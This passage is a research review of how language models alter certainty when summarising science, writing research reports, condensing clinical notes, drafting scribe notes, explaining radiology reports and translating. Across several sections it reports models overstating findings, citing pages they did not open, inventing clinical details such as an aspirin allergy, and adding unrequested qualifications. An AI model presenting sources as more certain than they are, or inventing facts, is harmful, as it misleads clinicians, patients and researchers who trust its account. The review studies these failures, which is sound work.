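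The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three kinds of broader claim:

- A generic statement covers a whole category without saying how many of its members it applies to, as in "parental warmth is protective".
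- A present-tense statement turns what happened in a study into what happens generally.
- An action-guiding statement turns a finding into a recommendation.

A text counted as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of these. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already did. The table shows how many more of the summaries did, in percentage points:

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
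|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet better. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude models in general did not differ significantly from the originals, but they count ChatGPT-4.5's increase of 21 points as significant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's increase was 20 points, so the difference between the companies is smaller than the significance results suggest.

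They also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. Press coverage, such as Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, described this as "five times more likely", but when an outcome is common, the ratio of the odds is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. In the table above, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries were generalised after a simple request, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is just over three times the share but more than seven times the odds.

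Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are mild, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated" in a summary of research linking bariatric surgery to less cancer. Others could affect treatment. One abstract reported that dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", although the conclusion it summarised did not mention safety.

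In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a critique of the study, Grawitch argues that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A reader who wants to know what a trial means for patients today needs some generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified, but they did not assess whether those in the summaries were. They judged the summaries against the scope of the original text, which is the right standard for someone who asked only for a summary.

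A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic statements (generics). It raises the possibility that models overuse generics because they overestimate their credibility. It did not repeat the summarisation test, so the rates in the table describe models from early 2025.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting the temperature to 0 for important summaries, because this reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. The Irvine team found the opposite effect on certainty, so temperature 0 is not a general safeguard. Both results can be right, because how broad a claim is differs from how confident it sounds, and the studies used different models and tasks.

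### Reports that combine many sources

Newer systems can search for sources and write a report that draws conclusions from dozens of them. They may quote each source accurately but still draw too strong a conclusion. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this "smoothing". In one of its examples, a report concluded that one design for image-generating models looked more promising than another. A cited paper found that people preferred images from the first design, but its results table showed that the first design did worse than the second on a different test.

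To measure smoothing, they extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A model judge scored the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5. These are the results on one of four sets of research questions:

| System | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
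|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These percentages measure something different from certainty distortion, because a report's conclusion has no single source sentence to compare it with. Some of the overstatement also comes from not reading the sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing. Their method may be strict, since an agent instructed to look for limitations will find some that most readers would consider minor.

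### When a model adds doubt

Some recent models do the opposite and weaken claims that their authors had stated firmly. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The prompt asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review. A claim counted as softened if the model weakened it or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision said that it did not hold or had not been shown:

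| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 0.2% |

GPT-6 Astra also added many qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph, typically saying that the results "do not by themselves establish" something. Two PhD students checked its revisions against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant. Even a justified retraction changes the source's certainty, so it would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the author had claimed, though an author who asked for a stronger paper might welcome it.

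How often the models softened claims depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added unsupported qualifications. In a separate test, six models softened 3% to 11% of claims when polishing, and 14% to 33% when asked to prepare for peer review, address a reviewer's likely concerns or expect harsh reviewers. GPT-6 Astra also added qualifications when asked simply to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, with no mention of review.

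These measures count only added doubt and weakened claims, so they don't show whether polishing made other claims stronger. They do show that a tendency to strengthen claims in one task can't be assumed in another. A user who wants to keep the original level of certainty should ask for that, since "make this accurate" can lead a model to judge the claim instead of reporting it.

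## How clinical summaries turn possible diagnoses into definite ones

A doctor who takes over a patient's care may read a summary before the full notes, or instead of them. If "possible pneumonia" in the notes has become "pneumonia" in the summary, the doctor may start treatment without ordering the test that would confirm the diagnosis or rule it out.

Different clinical hedges also require different responses from the next reader. "Possible pneumonia" means that pneumonia is one reasonable explanation. "Pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded" often describes the limits of a test. The scan may have been too poor to show a blood clot in the lungs, so the patient may need another scan even if nobody thinks a clot is likely. "CT to rule out aortic dissection" is a request to check for a torn aorta and doesn't mean that the patient has one.

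*Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% for the wording "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% for "benign cyst". If a summary changed the first wording to the second, the patient might not get a follow-up scan.

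Some hedges are just loose writing. *The rules of actionable reporting* (2026), a guide for radiologists, distinguishes between expressing real uncertainty and hedging to avoid commitment. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (2026), researchers reduced the share of indeterminate reports from 15.5% to 12.0% by reassessing the wording, without looking at the scans again. But appendicitis was more common among patients whose reports expressed more certainty, so the wording was still informative. A model given only the report can't check the scan, so it can't reliably tell whether "possible" reflects real uncertainty or habit.

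### A test built from clinical hedges

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often models keep this kind of doubt. They took 1,200 documents from two collections of hospital notes and pathology reports, favouring documents with a wide range of hedges. A program searched each document for cues such as "possible" and linked each cue to the diagnosis or finding it described. This produced 9,184 pairs at five levels:

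| Level | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then rewrote the documents as short handover summaries for another clinician and as plain-language versions for the patient. Each model did both tasks with a basic prompt and with a longer one that included a warning not to turn uncertain statements into definite ones.

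The main measures are:

- retained-target rate = pairs whose diagnosis appears in the output / all pairs in the source
- retained-uncertainty rate = retained pairs at the same level as in the source / retained pairs
- certainty-assertion rate = retained pairs stated outright, with no cue / retained pairs
- over-hedging rate = retained pairs moved to a less certain level / retained pairs

A fifth measure, the partial-certainty rate, counts retained pairs that moved towards certainty but kept some hedge.

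Take this invented note and summary:

> Note: Likely heart failure. Possible pneumonia. Pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded. No fracture. CT to rule out aortic dissection.
>
> Summary: Pneumonia. Possible heart failure and possible pulmonary embolism. No fracture.

Four of the five diagnoses appear in the summary, so the retained-target rate is 80%. Two of those four, the fracture and the embolism, have the right level of certainty, so the retained-uncertainty rate is 50%. The embolism counts because the scheme puts "possible" and "cannot be excluded" at the same level. The summary states pneumonia as definite, which makes the certainty-assertion rate 25%, and weakens "likely heart failure", which makes the over-hedging rate 25%.

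Leaving out the possible aortic dissection affects only the first rate, although it may be the most urgent item in the note. The next doctor would not learn that anyone had wanted to check for it.

### What the models kept

In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the basic prompt and the second is for the prompt with the warning:

| Model and task | Diagnoses retained | Right level, among those retained | Stated outright, among those retained |
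|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, summary | 55% / 68% | 43% / 63% | 42% / 25% |
| Gemini, summary | 50% / 62% | 46% / 63% | 38% / 24% |
| gpt-oss, summary | 53% / 59% | 44% / 56% | 38% / 29% |
| Claude, patient version | 33% / 37% | 34% / 43% | 45% / 40% |
| Gemini, patient version | 47% / 48% | 39% / 46% | 43% / 37% |
| gpt-oss, patient version | 48% / 51% | 38% / 48% | 43% / 34% |

Without the warning, the models kept the right level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the retained diagnoses and stated 38% to 45% as definite. They expressed too much uncertainty about only 1% to 2%. The warning improved every model's results on both tasks, but the best result was still only 62.5%.

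Multiplying the first two rates gives the share of all the source's pairs that reached the reader at the right level. With the basic prompt, this share ranged from 11% for Claude's patient versions to 24% for its summaries. With the warning, the highest share was 42%, also for Claude's summaries.

A good handover summary leaves out many normal findings, such as the absence of a fracture. But if it leaves out "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the reader may assume that nobody was concerned about a clot. The retained-target rate counts both kinds of omission equally.

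### Whether the models really lost that much

The rates depend on the program that labelled the source. Two of the researchers checked its labels for 891 pairs from 90 documents and found them 82% accurate on average. They did not check the scores given to the models' rewrites.

Du and colleagues explain how they found each diagnosis in a rewrite, but not how they decided its level of certainty. If they used the list of cues in the paper's appendix, they would have missed many ordinary phrases. The list has "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have", so "you may have pneumonia" would count as a definite diagnosis. Plain-language rewriting produces many phrases like this, which could partly explain why the patient versions scored worse. Those versions may also use "a blood clot in the lung" instead of "pulmonary embolism". The search could match some of these synonyms through a medical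 dictionary, but any diagnosis it missed would count as omitted.

Such errors would also exaggerate the tendency towards certainty. If the scoring program misses a hedge, it counts the diagnosis as unhedged, which adds to the certainty-assertion rate and never to the over-hedging rate.

Plain negations make up 35% of the pairs. If the models retained negated diagnoses as often as the others and always kept the "no", negations alone would contribute 35 percentage points to the retained-uncertainty rate. But Claude's total for patient versions was only 34%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong, or the scoring must have missed correct negations.

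The models may have left out more of the negations, which would be reasonable in a summary. The scoring may also have missed some, because the appendix lists "no" and "absence of" but not "not". With that list, "the scan did not show pneumonia" would count as a definite diagnosis of pneumonia. The models probably didn't turn many negations into diagnoses, since Gemini identified negations almost perfectly when asked to classify them directly. Separate results for each level would show how much the negations matter, but the paper gives only totals.

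The scale also has no level for a confirmed diagnosis. If a hospital note mentions "possible pneumonia" on the first day and a positive test on the third, the program would record only "possible pneumonia". A summary that correctly stated "pneumonia" would count as an error.

The four outcome rates for retained diagnoses should total 100%, but between 7% and 16% is unaccounted for. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these models drop clinical hedges, but the true rate could be well below two in five. The benefit of the warning is also uncertain, because the longer prompt also told models to stay close to the source's meaning and level of detail. They may therefore have copied more of the original cues, which the program detects best.

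### Why whole radiology reports show less distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, whose sentence-level results appear in the previous section, also tested longer passages. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, they had five models rewrite the entire findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports, each with at least one uncertain sentence. Only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty.

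Most of the gap between these figures and those of Du and colleagues could come from what each study counted. In an invented example, each report has ten sentences, one of them hedged, and a model drops the hedge in 40% of the reports. The model loses 40% of the hedges but changes the certainty of only 4% of the sentences. The same difference helps explain why Belem's team found more distortion in single radiology sentences, half of which it had chosen for sounding uncertain.

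The tasks also differed, since paraphrasing or simplifying a findings section requires less cutting than condensing a long hospital note into a brief handover. The scoring in the Irvine study was also more flexible. A model judge matched each source sentence with its counterpart in the rewrite and compared their meaning, so it could recognise "may have" as a hedge. Sentences with no counterpart did not count as distorted, so a model could leave out a doubtful diagnosis without raising its distortion score.

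Belem and colleagues tested the judge on 160 rewrites with known changes in certainty, and it generally identified the direction of the change correctly, but they have not checked its judgments of whole reports against those of human readers. Neither the low figure nor the high one is a general error rate. Three of the five models increased certainty at least twice as often as they decreased it, while Qwen3 and Llama did both about equally often.

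### Hedged diagnoses that stayed hedged

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, found much less inflation when they studied what happens when one model reads notes that another has written. For each of 300 hospital admissions, they chose a diagnosis that was absent from the record and had a model add it to an existing note as an unresolved possibility. Other models then read the record and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary.

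The main model included the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often occurs alongside the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across all the models tested, at most 0.6% of summaries stated the diagnosis as confirmed. For the main model, that is at most about one in 25 of the summaries that included the diagnosis.

Most of these models were newer than the three in the benchmark, and a model judge compared the summaries, as in the Irvine study. The planted diagnoses may also have been unusually easy to keep tentative. Nothing else in the record supported them, whereas a real "possible pneumonia" usually comes with a cough, a fever and a prescription for antibiotics, which can lead a model to drop the word "possible".

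These summaries could still do harm even though they kept the hedge, because the possible diagnosis should not have been in the record. Liu and colleagues explain how an AI tool might introduce one. A doctor may write that a cancer's return is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model could misread this as a diagnosis under consideration and record it as one, and the next model could then accurately copy the false possibility.

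### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, so it can lose doubt when it transcribes or when it summarises. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were recordings or scripts, some with actors as patients, and the scribes had no access to medical records.

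In one of their searches, they looked for plans or possibilities that a scribe had recorded as done or definite. In one consultation, a scribe recorded an ECG as performed that day, although reception still had to arrange it. In another, a scribe recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

The search produced 552 suspected errors serious enough to review, but the review upheld only 25 (4.5%). Two AI reviewers were told to reject any suspected error if they could defend doing so, and a third settled disagreements. Whether wording is too definite is often arguable, so this category had the lowest share upheld. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the reviewers a more lenient instruction on a sample of suspected errors of all kinds, the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. It accepted at least 63% in each of the larger categories, including this one. A figure for how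 often scribes lose hedges is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to count them.

The audit also found diagnoses missing from the notes. A clinician told a patient that their symptoms were "suggestive of something called gastroenteritis", but the note contained only the resulting advice and no diagnosis. There were 53 verified findings of this type, or about 32 distinct errors after removing duplicates, all from the same scribe.

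Unclear speech caused some of the most serious errors. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe filled in "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

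Clinicians can correct a draft before signing it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final notes across 62,811 sections. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections gained hedges where there had been none, while 3,135 lost all of theirs. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

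This suggests that scribes' drafts are often more certain than clinicians want, but it doesn't show that the scribes removed any hedges. The researchers did not compare the drafts with the conversations, and clinicians may add doubt that nobody voiced, sometimes for legal protection. The reworded passages were also longer, which left more room for hedges, and the list of hedging terms included common words such as "or" and "if". In nearly 90% of sections, clinicians replaced no hedging terms.

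Some doubt never reaches the draft note. According to Medical Economics (2026), a UK review of AI scribes noted that transcripts leave out silences, which can signal hesitation. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) describes similar concerns among clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory, two early users. The Medical Economics article includes a suggestion to mark a note yellow when the scribe could not make out a word. A yellow mark could have prompted someone to ask the patient with chest pain about allergies again.

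### Reports rewritten for patients

Patients increasingly read their own radiology reports, and language models can make these much easier to understand. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the originals at 2.16 and of the simplified versions at 4.04. The combined error rate was 7.2% across thirteen studies, and the rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9% across two.

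These rates are far below those in the Du benchmark, but they cover inaccurate, missing or fabricated information, with no separate count of lost hedges. A reviewer who sees "you have pneumonia" in place of "possible pneumonia" might call it inaccurate or accept it because it names the right disease. Another study, *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models* (2026), sorts errors into those that could harm patients and those that would not change how anyone interprets the disease, but has no category for changes in certainty.

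Bozer and Pekçevik (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*, did score the language of uncertainty. They asked free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to explain 100 reports, and two radiologists rated the answers from 0 to 2:

| Chatbot | Medical correctness | Language of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.97 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 1.97 | 1.18 |
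| Copilot | 1.97 | 1.62 |

The chatbots expressed very different amounts of doubt but all had the same correctness score, so a high correctness score is little evidence that an explanation has preserved the report's uncertainty. A high uncertainty score does not mean that the doubt came from the report either, because an answer could earn points for a general remark that the findings "may suggest several possibilities", whatever the radiologist had written. The researchers had selected reports with clear diagnostic findings, so Copilot may have been adding doubt.

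Patients' preferences can also create pressure to remove hedges. Alabed and colleagues cite research in which patients asked for unambiguous statements about whether their results were typical. A model asked for clear and reassuring language can easily write such a statement even when the radiologist is unsure and couldn't honestly make it.

### Whether readers act differently

Zafar and colleagues cite a study of children's abdominal ultrasounds in an emergency department, in which uncertain reports were more often followed by CT scans and longer stays. They attribute the extra scans to the wording and argue that more definite reports could have avoided them. But children who are hard to diagnose are likely to have both uncertain reports and more scans, however the radiologist words the report.

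There is less evidence about changes made by a model. A clinician working with Liu reviewed 24 pairs of summaries, and in seven of them the model had carried over a diagnosis that the clinician considered an unsupported possibility. The clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. This was one person's prediction about the effects of false doubt that the model had added.

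Du and colleagues have not yet tested whether lost hedges change decisions, but they plan studies with clinicians. Such a study could randomly assign doctors to read either a faithful summary or the same summary without its hedges, then compare the tests and treatments the doctors order.

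## What translation does to hedges, evidentials and double meanings

Languages differ in what they require a speaker to specify. The target language may force a choice that the source leaves open, or it may have no everyday equivalent for a form that expresses doubt. A translator therefore often can't keep a "might" or a "they" that someone paraphrasing English in English could always reuse, and uncertainty can disappear even when the translator understands the source perfectly.

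### Choices that the source leaves open

The English sentence "I was exhausted" doesn't show the speaker's gender. In Spanish the adjective agrees with the speaker, so a man says "estaba agotado" and a woman says "estaba agotada". English "you" becomes "tu" or "vous" in French, depending on how formal the relationship is. A Japanese noun usually doesn't show whether it's singular or plural, and Mandarin verbs have no tense, so a translator into English has to work out number and tense from the context.

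Sometimes the forced choice decides more than a grammatical detail. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, give this Finnish example:

> Kuningas on muslimi ja kuningatar kristitty. Hän on avulias ja ystävällinen.

The first sentence means that the king is a Muslim and the queen a Christian. The second means that "hän", which can be "he" or "she", is helpful and kind. In the translation, the speaker praises the king if the translator writes "he" and the queen if the translator writes "she".

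Zahraei and Emami collected 3,950 similar sentences in six languages without gendered pronouns. In about 40% of them, the context settled who the pronoun meant. A 2023 version of GPT-4 translated the pronoun correctly in 89% of those sentences but in only 36% of the whole set. These figures imply that it was right in about 1% of the sentences where the pronoun should have stayed ambiguous.

The standard was strict because the reference translations used "one" for a pronoun that leaves gender open ("One is helpful and kind"), which few translators would write. Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" because it can look plural. But in sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate also chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. Training a small translation model on similar sentences raised its accuracy on a test set to 87.6% but made its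 translations of ordinary text slightly worse.

Other studies found the same masculine default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that when the source gave no clue to gender, Llama 2 and the translation model TowerBase used masculine forms about 85% of the time. A version of Tower trained to follow instructions used feminine forms more often, in about 25% of cases. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translations of job titles from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages that have it. Every system tested favored masculine forms.

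These guesses are not always consistent, even about one person. *ConGA* (2026), a study of English-to-Italian translation, includes the line "you're still dry, you're just being nice". The Italian version uses the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" but the masculine "bravo" for "nice".

A masculine form doesn't necessarily mean that someone is a man, however. In Spanish and French, it is also the conventional form for a person of unknown gender. In Russian, speakers use the masculine "врач" ("doctor") even for a doctor they know to be a woman, because the feminine "врачиха" sounds rude. ConGA counts every masculine form as masculine, which suits a study of bias but may overstate how often an Italian reader would conclude that the person is a man. The reader can't tell whether the masculine was used because the person is a man or because it is the convention.

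In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) argue that a good system should be confident about gender when the source settles it and uncertain when it doesn't. In one test sentence, a mechanic calls to say that "she" has finished a repair. Another version uses "they" instead. An ideal system would nearly always translate the first mechanic as a woman and would split its translations of the second evenly between genders. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from older translation systems. The systems that did well on the clear sentences were not necessarily less certain about the ambiguous ones.

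### Notes that keep both readings

A Spanish writer can leave the gender open by writing "agotado/a". Miao, Zhu and Jiang (2026), in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction*, tested whether language models do this and what happens when they don't. They simulated a customer service assistant that translates an English message into a short note in another language and then deletes the original, so a later step has only the note.

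The researchers wrote 300 pairs of messages, with help from language models. One message in each pair left a personal detail unspecified and the other stated it. A hundred pairs concerned the sender's gender, in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Another hundred concerned a brother or sister in Mandarin, which has separate words for an older brother ("gege") and a younger one ("didi"). The rest concerned relatives such as a grandmother, who is "waipo" on the mother's side and "nainai" on the father's.

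Five models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families wrote the notes, with instructions not to assume unstated details. When the message left the detail open, 52.5% of the notes still used one form and only 4.9% gave both. The models guessed in 74% of the notes on gender and 78% of those on siblings, but in only 5% of those on grandparents and other relatives, where more general Mandarin words were available. In a separate test with Japanese, where honorifics marking seniority are optional, the models marked it in 14.5% of notes. The models therefore guessed most often when the grammar made it hard to avoid choosing.

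The models also used the general words in 132 of 180 notes about relatives who the sender had explicitly said were on the father's side. When the models later answered questions from these notes, they recovered that fact from only seven.

Miao and colleagues then had the models use the notes in two ways. In one task, a model answered a multiple-choice question about the detail, with "not stated" as an option. In the other, it wrote an English email handing the case to a colleague, so that the information went from English into another language and back:

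| Task and material available | Stated details recovered | Share of the model's assertions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Question, with the original message | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| Question, with only the note | 34.2% | 89.8% |
| English email, with the original message | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| English email, with only the note | 23.6% | 62.1% |

When answering questions, the models usually treated a form such as "agotada" as routine grammar and chose "not stated", even if the customer had given her gender. More than a third of the genders, ages and family relationships the models mentioned in the emails were wrong or unsupported. The round trip through another language added false details and lost true ones. Some of the losses in the emails may be harmless, since a colleague doesn't always need to know a customer's gender.

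Longer chains lost more. When a model condensed the original and the note into a two-sentence summary before the original was discarded, question answering recovered only 13.1% of the stated details. As with repeated paraphrasing, a later model can't restore a distinction that an earlier one removed.

As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose a convention shared by the model that writes the note and the model that reads it. The writer uses a paired form for unstated details and a single form for stated ones, and the reader interprets them accordingly. With the largest Gemma model, this raised the share of stated details recovered in the question task from 23.7% to 84.7%, without adding unsupported ones.

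The smallest Qwen model often ignored the convention, so they added a check before the deletion of the message. Software swaps every gendered word in the note for its opposite, such as "agotado" for "agotada", and calculates how strongly the message supports the original wording:

support = (1/k) × [ln(P(note | message) / P(note | blanked message)) − ln(P(swapped note | message) / P(swapped note | blanked message))]

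Here k is the number of words swapped, and the blanked message keeps only the sender's name and the booking number. Suppose (with invented numbers) that restoring the message's text makes "agotada" 20 times as probable and "agotado" only twice as probable. The support is ln 20 − ln 2, or about 2.3, which is above the cut-off of 1, so the note keeps "agotada". If restoring the text makes both words ten times as probable, the support is zero. The message contains no evidence either way, so the software writes "agotado/a".

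The check reduced the share of unjustified single forms in the smallest model's notes from 53.7% to 20.7%. But the reader of those notes had been told to trust single forms, so it asserted an unsupported detail in 27.0% of the questions about open messages, compared with 2.3% before the convention. A notation for uncertainty can therefore increase unsupported claims if the writer doesn't use it reliably. The models also sometimes used paired forms for details that the customer had stated, which added doubt that wasn't in the source.

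If a text mentions several people, paired forms quickly become hard to read. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a system that links each pair to a person in the source. The reader can then choose a gender for each person, and all the words about that person change together, which would prevent a mixture like "asciutta" and "bravo".

### Sentences with two structures

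Some sentences have two meanings because readers can group the words in two ways. One Chinese example is 保护主人的猫 (bǎohù zhǔrén de māo), word for word "protect owner *de* cat", where "de" links a description or an owner to a noun. It means "the cat that protects its owner" if "protect owner" describes the cat, and "protect the owner's cat" if only "owner" goes with "cat". English has no equally short phrase with both meanings.

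Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had several models translate this phrase 50 times each. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions, the kind most people use. The first figure in each pair is the share of translations about a cat that protects its owner, and the second is the share about protecting the owner's cat:

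| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% / 42% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% / 46% | 100% / 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% / 86% | 0% / 100% |

Each of the four instruction-trained models gave the same reading every time, but the two smaller models chose one reading and the two larger models chose the other. Checking a translation by running the same model again would therefore miss the ambiguity, but comparing a smaller model's translation with a larger model's would reveal it.

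To measure this variety across thousands of sentences, Mo and colleagues grouped each set of translations by meaning and calculated its semantic entropy:

entropy = − sum over meanings of (share of translations with that meaning × log of that share)

The entropy is zero if all 50 translations mean the same thing, and rises as they spread over more meanings. For the base version of Qwen3 8B, it averaged 1.32 for ambiguous sentences and 1.07 for similar unambiguous ones. For the instruction-trained version, the figures were 0.41 and 0.31. The base model's translations of unambiguous sentences also varied a lot, so much of its variety must come from loose or faulty translation. Variety across 50 attempts doesn't help a user who sees only one, since each translation still presents a single reading as the meaning.

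A model that recognised the ambiguity could add a note. When Mo and colleagues asked 12 instruction-trained models whether sentences from their collection were ambiguous, the models' accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%. Answering "no" to every question would have been right 58% of the time, and only two models beat that.

The models gave one-word answers, which may understate what they can do. Reasoning step by step made the answers more balanced, but the task remained difficult. In one case, Qwen3 32B correctly found that a phrase could mean either "all the damaged equipment" or "the completely damaged equipment". It then decided that the first meaning was more natural and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous. Choosing the more natural meaning would be sensible when translating, but the task was to judge whether the phrase had a second meaning.

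The models in this study are one or two generations old, and some of the second readings are far-fetched. For example, people nearly always use the sentence 保护的是弱者 to mean that someone protects the weak, though it can in theory mean that the weak do the protecting. No model produced that second meaning in any of its translations, and few readers would want a note about it.

Translating an ambiguous phrase doesn't always require choosing one meaning. Mo and colleagues point out that an unclear Chinese pronoun can often be translated as an equally unclear English one. Translation can also create a double meaning. For example, the French "depuis" refers only to time, but it can be translated as "since", which can also mean "because".

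### Hedges and hearsay

Turkish has two past-tense endings that differ in how the speaker knows about an event. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, illustrate them with a pair of sentences:

| Turkish | Word by word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmet Ali'yi gördü. | Ahmet Ali see + direct past | Ahmet saw Ali. |
| Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş. | Ahmet Ali see + indirect past | Apparently, Ahmet saw Ali. |

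The second speaker heard about the event or inferred it. English has no such ending, so the translator has to add a word to show this, but "Ahmet saw Ali" is complete and natural without one. Adding a word can also force the translator to choose between hearsay and inference, because "reportedly" implies hearsay, whereas the Turkish ending covers both.

The endings don't correspond exactly to sources of information, either. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences in which the information always came from someone else. The source was either official, such as a text message from the council about the water supply, or less reliable, such as the lady next door. Of the completions that used one of the two endings, 68% had the direct one when the source was official and 52% when it was less reliable. So the choice also reflects how much the speaker trusts the information.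 A translator who added "I saw" or "definitely" to every direct past would often be wrong.

Google's Gemma 3 27B used the direct ending far more often, in 98.5% of its usable completions for trustworthy sources and 88.9% for unreliable ones. Results for the other nine models were mixed, and some moved in the opposite direction from people. The models were filling in blanks rather than translating, but the results suggest how hearsay might be lost in a chain of translations. If a translation into English dropped the "apparently", a model with Gemma's bias toward the direct ending would probably use it when translating the sentence back.

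There is much less evidence about hedges and evidentials in translation than about gender. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a well-known collection of 36,476 examples of translation errors in 146 language pairs, covers modal verbs such as "might", but it tests metrics, the software that scores translations, and not the systems that translate. In one example, a German sentence says that a new rule "könnte" ("could") end a freedom. A good metric should score the correct English translation, which uses "could", higher than the incorrect one, which uses "will".

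BLEU, a traditional metric, counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. The reference in this example has "might", so "could" and "will" are both a mismatch and the two translations get the same score. Amrhein and colleagues count a tie as a failure:

score = (correct choices − failures) / (correct choices + failures)

On a broad group of errors that includes modal verbs, BLEU scored −0.25, which means it rated the correct translation higher only about 37% of the time. The average for 24 metrics was 0.33, or about 67%. The best, COMETKiwi, which compares the translation with the source instead of a reference, reached about 82%. The metrics date from 2022, and these figures don't show how often translation systems turn "might" into "will", because the researchers made that change by hand. But a developer who relied on a metric like BLEU could easily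 have missed the problem.

### When a literal hedge is wrong

Keeping every hedge may not preserve the certainty of the source, because some languages require a hedge where others don't. In Japanese, a speaker can say "I am cold" directly ("watashi wa samui") but normally can't say the same of someone else. "My mother is cold" has to become something like "haha wa samusoo da", literally "my mother seems cold". The grammar requires "seems" even if she has just told the speaker she is freezing.

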